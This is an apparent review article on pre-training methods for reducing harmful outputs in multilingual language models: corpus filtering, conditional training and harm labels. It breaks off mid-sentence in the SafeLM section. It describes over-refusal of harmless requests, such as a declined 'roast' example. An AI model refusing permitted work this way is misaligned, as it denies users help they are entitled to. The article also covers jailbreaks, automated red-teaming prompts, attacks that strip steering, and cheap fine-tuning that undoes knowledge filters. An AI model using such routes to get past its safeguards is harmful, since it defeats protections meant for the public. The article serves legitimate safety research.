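# Pre-training methods for reducing harmful outputs in multilingual language models

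## What counts as a harmful output, and when in training can it be reduced?

Given some words, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, picks one, and repeats. Because it learns from very large collections of human writing, it can produce insults, threats and instructions for hurting people. Developers can try to make such outputs rarer during pre-training, when the model first learns from raw text, or later, when they train it to behave as a chat assistant.

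Researchers don't agree on what counts as harmful. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 papers and found that toxicity (roughly, abusive or demeaning language) was the most common category, though crime, discrimination and mental health were also common. Some papers used a single broad category and one used 44, and the definitions differed enough to make the datasets hard to merge. Harm also varies with language and place. In South-East Asia, for example, "banana" can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has supposedly taken on Western values (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*), but an English list of offensive words would not contain it.

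### From raw text to assistant

Apertus is a family of multilingual models from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. It is a convenient example to follow because its developers publish the data and recipe for every stage of training. The smaller version has 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Pre-training is the first and longest stage. Apertus 1.0 went through 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), mostly from web pages, with some code and mathematics, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report. The standard objective is to predict each token from the ones before it:

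$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the corpus, and x for a sequence of T tokens from that corpus. x_t is the token at position t, and x_{<t} is everything before it. P_θ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next, and 𝔼 is the average over the corpus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same expression without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 100. Apertus 1.0 used a variant that leaves out about 2% of tokens, which keeps the model from memorising passages word for word.

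Nothing in this formula refers to harm. An abusive forum post and a soup recipe count in the same way, and the model lowers its loss by learning to predict both. Developers who want to reduce harm at this stage therefore have to change the text, label it, or alter the loss. (The Apertus team did drop the web pages that its classifiers scored as most toxic, in nine languages.)

Midtraining is the last part of pre-training, when developers mix in selected data and lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. In Apertus 1.0, this "cooldown" began after 13.5 trillion tokens and added Wikipedia, translated sentence pairs and some instructions with answers. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger,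 Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on another fully open model family, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training followed by 100 billion of midtraining.

Text used before post-training can already change how a model handles harmful requests, and repeating it can make safety worse. For Apertus 1.5, the developers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on roughly another 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, with a second cooldown near the end that included about 3 billion tokens in instruction format. When Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, repeated the instruction data five times, benchmark scores rose but safety behaviour got worse. They attribute the decline in safety to overfitting on the few refusals in the data.

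Pre-training produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may continue it with an answer or with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts paired with the desired answers. The loss is again next-token prediction, but it is computed only on the answer tokens. The text part of the Apertus 1.5 SFT data contains 3,707,851 examples, of which 13,765 (less than 0.4%) come from a dedicated safety set. The developers replaced the answers in that set because some of the originals refused harmless requests and others complied with dangerous ones.

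SFT trains a model on good answers but doesn't teach it which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds this comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual version, in which the SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, so that it gives higher scores to the answers people preferred. They then train the language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of the SFT model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) documents repeated rounds of RLHF on Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

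Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under the RLHF objective fixes the reward, up to a term that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. That lets developers train on the pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

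D is now a set of comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and 𝔼 is the average over them. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to answer y. π_ref is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The ratio of the two, ρ(y), is how many times likelier the answer has become since training on the pairs began. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant; a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so ρ is 1 for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss for that pair to about 0.63. Training adjusts the model most on pairs it still ranks in the wrong order.

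The DPO loss also doesn't measure harm. If the preferred answer in a pair refuses a harmless question, DPO still trains the model to refuse.

After a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model wrote 12 answers to each of about 240,000 prompts. Instead of using human preferences, the project had another language model score the answers for helpfulness, and the best and worst for each prompt became a DPO pair. According to Xu and colleagues, this stage raised the average on their safety benchmarks by 3.9 points, even though the scores covered only helpfulness. Some of the prompts concerned safety, and for those a sensible refusal may well have counted as the helpful answer. A short final stage then used 8,354 English safety prompts to bring the model closer to the project's published charter.

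### Three things called harm reduction

Researchers use "reducing harmful outputs" to describe three different results: a base model continues text less toxically, an assistant refuses harmful requests, or a model lacks dangerous knowledge and so could not help even if it complied.

Instructions for opening a padlock without its key are a mild example of a harmful output. They can be clear without containing rude words, so a developer who removes abusive pages from the corpus may get a politer model that explains how to open the padlock just as well. Fine-tuning on refusals can produce an assistant that declines the question, but it still has the knowledge and may reveal it if someone asks for a short story about a locksmith. It may also continue a forum quarrel with more abuse, since declining questions is a different skill from continuing text politely. If the developer instead removes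 every page about locks, the model will know little about padlocks, but it will be no politer, and without examples of declining, it will probably guess at an answer.

Researchers measure each kind of harmful output differently. To test continuations, they have a model complete the openings of sentences and run a classifier on the results. The toxicity rate is the share of texts that score above a set toxicity threshold, so changing the threshold changes the rate even if the model stays the same. For refusals, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers with harmful content. The "attack" may be a jailbreak (an elaborate prompt written to get round the model's training) or just a plain question. Tests of dangerous knowledge are more like exams, but the aim is a low score.

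Few teams can read thousands of outputs by hand, so most use a judge, which is a classifier or language model that labels each output as harmful, safe or refused. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends partly on the judge, which may make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

A model can reach a perfect ASR of zero by refusing every request, which would make it useless, so studies also need to report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Which requests count as harmless is a matter of policy. In one of the SFT examples from Touvron and colleagues, a user asks for a brutal "roast" with swearing, and the sample response declines and recommends constructive feedback. Some readers would call that good behaviour and others over-refusal, so the over-refusal count depends on who writes the test.

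Neither number captures every failure. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) objects that existing multilingual benchmarks only check whether a model refuses, so they miss a model that goes along with a user's dangerous premise. It adds that broken grammar often makes results hard to interpret in languages a model handles badly. A model that produces gibberish in a language may have a very low ASR in that language.

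### Many languages, and mostly English safety data

A multilingual model processes all its languages with the same parameters. Apertus 1.0, for example, splits all text into fragments from one vocabulary of 131,072 entries and trains on them with the same loss. This sharing makes cross-lingual transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it, so a change that developers train in one language may or may not appear in another.

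Languages have very unequal shares of the pre-training text. Apertus has a relatively broad corpus of 1,811 languages, but non-English text makes up only about 40% of the data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the languages roughly in proportion to their presence on the web, and the amount of text drops so sharply from one language to the next that they applied quality and toxicity filters to no more than 20 of them. Post-training covered only 149 languages.

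Researchers call a language high-resource if a lot of text is available in it and low-resource if little is. A common scale runs from class 0, for languages with practically no usable data, to class 5, which includes English and Spanish. In their review of work beyond English, Krasnodębska and colleagues found that 89.7% of the safety datasets included at least one class 5 language and 7.7% included one from class 0.

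Safety research leans further towards English than the training text does. Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for language technology. For 2024 they counted 118 safety papers on English alone (77%) and 35 that covered other languages. They describe a widening gap, and the difference in the number of papers did grow, from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the English-only share moved between about 73% and 86% with no clear trend. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language, and about half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. The survey covered a single group of venues and found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so it is only a sample of the field. Safety datasets show a similar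 pattern. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier count in which 113 of 144 were exclusively English.

This is partly because new work builds on existing benchmarks, attack prompts and judges, which mostly exist in English first. Many non-English datasets are machine translations of the English ones, which is cheaper than asking native speakers to write new prompts. But the translations can be poor. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found that the Hausa portion of one dataset fell below its creators' own threshold for translation quality, while Swahili from the same pipeline passed comfortably. They also found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in the African languages they studied.

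Developers have also been selective about which languages their safety work covers. Meta tested Llama 2-Chat only in English before its release in 2023. Yong and colleagues found that, of 24 top-ranked models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages and just 5 reported multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. Their survey also reproduces older results in which Vicuna, a chat model from 2023, scored 94.0 for harmlessness in English and 18.4 in Bengali, a gap that an average across languages could hide.

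### Early or late?

It is unclear whether reducing harm during pre-training works better than reducing it later, or whether the answer is the same in every language. One argument for acting early is that a model that never learned to produce abuse has nothing to suppress, whereas post-training has to work with whatever the model learned in pre-training. On the other hand, Rafailov and colleagues point out that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes in order to correct them, which is a reason to let a model learn widely and select its behaviour afterwards. Both approaches are harder to apply across many languages. A corpus filter needs a classifier for each language it covers, and refusal training in English helps a Bengali speaker only as far as it transfers to Bengali. Most controlled pre-training experiments used English text, while most multilingual results come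 from fine-tuning and preference training, so very few experiments compare early and late interventions across languages.

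## Does removing harmful text from the corpus make a model safer?

The most direct way to change what a model learns in pre-training is to delete harmful documents from the corpus first. In experiments on English text, this has made base models less toxic and kept them from learning about particular dangerous subjects. But it has also made models worse at recognising abuse, and there is some evidence that it makes later detoxification harder. Every filter also removes some harmless text.

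### How a filter works

A web corpus can contain billions of documents, too many for people to read. Developers therefore label a small sample as harmful or harmless, by hand or with a large language model, and train a lightweight classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier then scores every document in the corpus, usually between 0 and 1, and developers remove those that score above a chosen threshold.

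Developers can also mask the harmful passage instead of dropping the whole document. The passage stays as context for the text that follows, but its tokens don't count towards the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce them.

A filter's recall is the share of harmful documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 5% (50,000) are harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 80% and a precision of 50%. It flags 80,000 documents, half of them harmless. Removing them leaves 920,000 documents, of which 10,000 are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 5% to about 1.1%. The corpus also loses 40,000 harmless documents, or about 4.2% of all its harmless documents.

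A lower threshold catches more and costs more. Say recall rises to 95% and precision falls to 25%. Only 2,500 harmful documents remain (0.3%), but 142,500 harmless ones are gone, which is 15% of the total. In general, if h is the harmful share of the corpus, r the recall and p the precision:

$$\text{harmful share left} = \frac{h(1-r)}{1-hr/p}, \qquad \text{harmless share lost} = \frac{hr(1-p)}{p(1-h)}$$

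Precision also depends on how common harmful text is. If only 0.5% of the documents were harmful and the first classifier kept the same error rates, its precision would drop from 50% to about 9%. Filters for rare subjects therefore tend to discard a lot of harmless text for each harmful document they catch.

### Filtering for toxicity

In 2023 most developers filtered their data, but few published evidence on what the filters did. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 English models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the corpus at a time. One of their corpora was C4, a collection of English web pages from 2019. They scored its documents with Jigsaw's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on labelled comments from online forums. They then filtered the corpus at thresholds from 0.95, which kept 98% of the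 data, down to 0.3, which kept 61%.

The more toxic text Longpre and colleagues removed, the less toxic the models' continuations became. But the models also did worse when fine-tuned to identify toxic text, which matters for content moderation. Average performance on question answering fell by 2.7% with the strictest filter. Longpre and colleagues point out that this could be partly because the model had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of documents raised the average by 1.7%.

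They also tested quality filters, which keep documents that resemble reference sources such as Wikipedia and books. These filters improved question answering and toxicity recognition even though they removed data, but they also increased toxic generation. This may be partly because well-edited text can still be offensive. In the Pile, the study's second corpus, books scored high on quality but contained the most profane and sexual material, and leaving them out reduced toxic generation. That doesn't fully explain the result, because a filter that removed the highest-quality documents also made generation more toxic. When a developer uses both kinds of filter, the quality filter may offset some of the toxicity filter's benefit.

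The Perspective API scored both the training documents and the models' outputs, which is a weakness in the design. If the API misses some kind of abuse, that abuse gets through the filter and goes uncounted in the results. The measured drop in toxicity could therefore be larger than the drop a human reader would notice.

The study also measured toxic generation in models without safety training, whereas most people now use post-trained models. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some toxic text in the corpus can make the finished model less toxic, because it gives later methods a clearer representation of toxicity to work on.

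Their argument is about how models represent concepts. A model seems to store many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading text). It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

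v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, so entanglement runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same line). If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may overlap heavily with that of an unrelated concept. In that case, pushing the model away from toxicity will damage the other concept too. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only 4 dimensions, a rare pattern's entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of it to the training data.

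"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" describes an experiment that trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. Every version got the same amount of C4 text, while the 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. Simple classifiers reading the model's internal activations could tell toxic from harmless text slightly better on average in the 25% version than in the version without 4chan. The 25% version also had more parts whose activations made the classifiers especially accurate.

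The table gives their results for clean data and for 10% 4chan. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are English tests of toxic continuation, scored here from 0 to 100. Loss is the prediction loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better on all three measures. "Steering" shifts the model's activations away from the toxicity direction during text generation and requires no further training.

| Method applied after pre-training | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
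|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

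With no further steps after pre-training, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly worse than the model trained without it. After direct preference optimization (DPO), it was much better than the model trained without 4chan data, with almost the same loss. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the gain was only about two points.

The steering results look the most dramatic, but strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, since their losses are close (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, it is less toxic than the clean model on both tests at nearly equal loss.

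Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak attack with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering on both models, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference is 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

They call their result a definitive answer to whether to filter toxic data. That seems too strong a claim to base on a single English model with a billion parameters and at most 26 billion training tokens, when Apertus 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion. The benefit under steering also shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the corpus, and nobody knows where that threshold lies for a larger model. The DPO result is still a good reason not to judge a filter by the base model alone. A developer who publishes the base model has more reason to filter, because users can run it without any detoxification.

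### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Dangerous knowledge should be easier than toxicity to remove without harming the model's other abilities. It is tied to particular subjects, and a small share of the documents may contain most of it, whereas toxic language can appear in text on any subject. There is also less of a conflict between preventing the model from generating harmful text and keeping its ability to recognise it, because the developer wants the model to lack this knowledge.

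In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could be relevant to weapons. They trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of mostly English text, the last 50 billion in a midtraining phase. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on such biology. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A weaker version had a classifier recheck the flagged midtraining documents and dropped only 4.96% of all midtraining documents. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

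The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original test right, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer without reading the question itself. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

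A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, at first did about as well as filtering. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject. Filtering also remained effective through up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on the removed subject itself, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods did.

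Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A model with web search could get around the filter in the same way. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a helpful abstract.

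Ten thousand steps of training isn't expensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, estimate that someone with suitable text and the skill to use it could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than 100 dollars. Their own study directly measured the cost of undoing filtering in protein language models.

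Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral sequences but did nearly as well on other proteins. The gap grew with model size. As the unfiltered models got larger, their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale, compared with 0.071 for the filtered models. Because the models involve no human language, the study is evidence about filtering in general but not about differences between human languages.

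The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had left out. This restored sequence prediction to the level of the unfiltered model at every size. Larger models needed more computation, but fine-tuning even the largest cost only 47 to 79 dollars. This estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. For other subjects, finding the data might be the hardest part. The researchers trained each model only once, and they measured how well the models predict viral proteins, which is very different from measuring how much they would help an attacker.

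The two studies agree more than they first appear to. Filtering is much harder to undo than the post-training methods that *Deep Ignorance* tested, but someone with the missing data and a copy of the model can still undo it with few resources. Filtering is probably more useful when people can only prompt the model, or when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose and would otherwise weaken its safeguards by accident.

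Developers of large commercial models use this kind of filtering too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company wanted to publish the model's weights without making the most capable hacking tools more widely available. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%.

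The 9.5-point drop is modest, and K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3% on the same test. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new filter couldn't remove what K3 had already learned (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which the company deliberately kept. Because Moonshot changed the corpus and the reinforcement learning together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from filtering.

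### What filters remove by mistake

A filter's overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the worked example, the first filter removed 4.2% of the harmless documents. If 10,000 of the harmless documents were in a minority dialect and the filter removed 40% of them, those 4,000 documents would account for only a tenth of its mistakes, and the overall rate would still be 4.2%.

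The original developers of the C4 corpus dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, first compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a classifier to sort the pages by variety of English. They found that the word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. Among 50 removed pages that mentioned the words "lesbian" and "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. In a larger sample of removed pages, only 31% fell into groups that were mostly about sex, and some of the other groups covered medicine, science and law. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word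 lists at all.

Replacing word lists with classifiers has not stopped filters from disproportionately removing African American Language. Longpre and colleagues cite evidence that the Perspective API, a classifier, is far more accurate than word lists, though they acknowledge that it flags some neutral text as toxic and reflects the values of the people who labelled its training data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 newer automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English.

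Deas and colleagues also found that the classifier used to measure the loss of African American Language often mislabels other text as the dialect. They asked three native speakers to check C4 pages that it had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 45% of the pages classified with the least confidence and 23% of those classified with the most. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rap artists' names. The 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported therefore covers both real dialect and text that only shares some of its vocabulary, so the loss of real dialect could be higher or lower. The finding about 13 of 16 filters has the same weakness, because the same classifier picked the texts.

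Evidence that doesn't depend on the dialect classifier also shows that filters treat groups unevenly. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English models and tested the filters they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also left vulnerable groups less represented in the data.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four pre-training filters on English web sentences. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs caught a slightly higher share of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences. One of these, apparently from a review, compared a drag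 queen character to the activist Sylvia Rivera.

The 88.5% figure doesn't estimate how often filters are wrong across the web, because Stranisci and colleagues chose the 500 annotated sentences to include many on which the automated systems disagreed, and both annotators were linguistics students from the same research group. Developers also usually filter whole documents, and a sentence that looks harmless alone may come from an abusive page. The audit also found mistakes in the other direction, with 2,948 sentences passing all four filters even though a separate safety model classed them as toxic or demeaning.

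Keeping all dialect text isn't an obvious solution either. The native speakers recognised African American Language in some C4 pages, but thought about half of those pages were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The speakers also judged 28.9% of the pages inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes, even though these pages had already passed the word list. But the three speakers hardly agreed about which pages those were, so a filter trained on one speaker's labels would remove text that another wanted to keep.

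## Can labels let a model learn from harmful text without producing it?

Developers can also leave harmful text in the corpus and label it as harmful. The model then learns from all of the text, and the operator steers it away from the labelled kind during generation. Unlike deletion, labelling lets the model see enough abuse to recognise it. But it also leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so it can't replace the filters in *Deep Ignorance*. In experiments on English text, labels have made base models less toxic and assistants harder to jailbreak, although the methods for assistants also needed changes to post-training or to how the model generates text.

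### Conditional training

In conditional training, a developer scores each piece of text and puts a special token for "good" or "bad" in front of it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this against several alternatives. For toxicity, they split documents into sentences and used Detoxify, a classifier trained on labelled online comments, to estimate how likely each sentence was to be toxic. The "human preferences" in the title are therefore a classifier's estimates. Training then uses ordinary next-token prediction on the labelled text:

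$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\log P_\theta(c_1, s_1, c_2, s_2, \ldots, c_n, s_n)\right], \qquad c_i = \begin{cases}\text{good} & \text{if } R(s_i) \ge t\\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here s_1 to s_n are the sentences of document x, and c_i is the token in front of sentence i. R(s_i) is the sentence's score, which is higher for less toxic text, and t is the cut-off. To generate text, the developer gives the model the "good" token first and then prevents it from generating either special token, so it can't switch to "bad" partway through.

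A sentence seems to have counted as good only if Detoxify gave it a toxicity probability below about 0.06%, a strict cut-off that probably gave many harmless sentences the "bad" token. These errors matter less than they would with a filter, because the model still learns from the mislabelled sentences. But if a classifier misclassifies a dialect as abusive, the labels will teach the model to avoid writing in that dialect.

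Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use a simplified formula to explain why a label changes what a model writes. An ordinary model has to infer from the preceding text what kind of document it is in. If there are only two kinds, abusive and polite, the probability that the next token is w works out as:

$$P(w) = P(\text{abusive})\,P(w \mid \text{abusive}) + P(\text{polite})\,P(w \mid \text{polite})$$

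These probabilities also depend on the preceding text. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a text will turn abusive, and a certain insult comes next 20% of the time in abusive text and 0.1% of the time in polite text. An ordinary model should give the insult a probability of about 2%. If the opening is hostile enough to raise the chance of abuse to 90%, the probability rises to 18%. If a label fixes the text as polite, the probability is 0.1% with either opening. Real models follow the label imperfectly, so a hostile prompt still has some effect.

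Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the standard style guide. The text for the first two tasks came from the Pile, which is mostly English.

Each model generated 4,096 texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a drop of about 92%. These scores are average probabilities from the Detoxify classifier, not the share of texts that were toxic. Detoxify also scored the training sentences, a weakness also found in the filtering study by Longpre and colleagues.

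The table lists the objectives that Korbak and colleagues compared. GLUE is a set of English language-understanding tests. The averages are the toxicity models' scores after further training on each test.

| Objective | What it does with low-scoring text | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | Treats it like any other text | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Puts a "bad" token in front of it | 71.4 |
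| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the others | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of its tokens | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it scores below a predicted value | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight according to its score | 58.2 |

Conditional training gave the lowest toxicity score, and filtering came second. Their GLUE scores differ by about as much as scores from repeated runs, so the difference isn't evidence that labels preserve more ability than filtering. Conditional training had a clearer advantage on a separate test of predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering did better on Python style. The two regression methods reduced toxicity only slightly.

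Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, improving them over ten rounds. The worst prompt they list for the ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. Unlikelihood training led to even less toxic replies, but that model was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. For every objective, the prompts were still getting more effective after ten rounds.

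### Would the same labels work later?

Korbak and colleagues also tested introducing the labels late, by taking ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pre-training and using labels only for the remaining tokens. None of these models scored as well as those trained with labels from the start. For personal information, where a lower score is better, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The models that got labels late were also easier to prompt into producing toxic text and personal information.

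This test gave fine-tuning a far larger share of training than usual, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The model with labels from the start saw twice as many labelled tokens as one of the models that got labels only during fine-tuning, and ten times as many as the other. Korbak and colleagues link the benefit to the amount of feedback. The late models also had to learn two new tokens, which made them worse for about the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. A fairer test would give the early and late models the same number of labelled tokens and let the late one recover from the addition of the new tokens.

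The experiment also doesn't show that conditional training beats today's post-training. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it did worse than their supervised methods. DPO didn't exist yet, and the models were very small base models rather than chat assistants, so the result is best read as early evidence.

Later work has used labels on larger models, though often for other purposes. Google put control tokens in a fraction of the pre-training data for PaLM 2, a multilingual model, and Korbak and colleagues report good results on toxicity. *Introspective X Training* (2026) puts a quality rating or a written critique in front of each training document. The critique explains why the document got its rating, which a single token can't do. But the ratings concern quality, so a harmful document could still get a high rating if it is well written.

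Castillo and colleagues replaced the two tokens with 844 labels for topics and other properties of text. Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives the labels through a separate channel that the prompt can't write to. The researchers built the labels from features inside another language model, so they didn't have to decide in advance which behaviours to control.

Researchers tested this control by steering models towards a concept, then searching for text to add to the prompt that would make the model drop it. Under one such attack, Mancelle-3B, steered through the separate channel, kept 92% of its original concept score, while two stronger models steered by an ordinary prompt kept 26% and 19%. The separate channel also did better in a comparison of models with about 400 million parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks, the labelled model scored between 1.25 and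 1.50 out of 2, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

This addresses the main weakness of a "good" token, which is that the prompt can counteract it. But Castillo and colleagues measured whether a concept appeared in the answers, not whether the answers were harmful. An attacker who could alter the model's internal activations also removed most of the steering. Labelling also takes a lot of computation. Mancelle-3B was trained on the same 54 billion tokens of text nearly ten times, and labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would have taken about half as much computation as the pre-training.

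### SafeLM's harmfulness tag

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, an English model with 1.7 billion parameters, using several safety measures at once. One of them is a special token that marks potentially unsafe content. Two classifiers scored the training text for harm, and the researchers inserted the token at a random 5% of positions in the unsafe text and never in safe text.

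Conditional training uses the label as an instruction at the start. SafeLM's tag works more like an alarm, because the model learns to predict when it will appear. If the tag appears at about 5% of positions in unsafe text and nowhere else, a well-trained model should give it roughly this probability:

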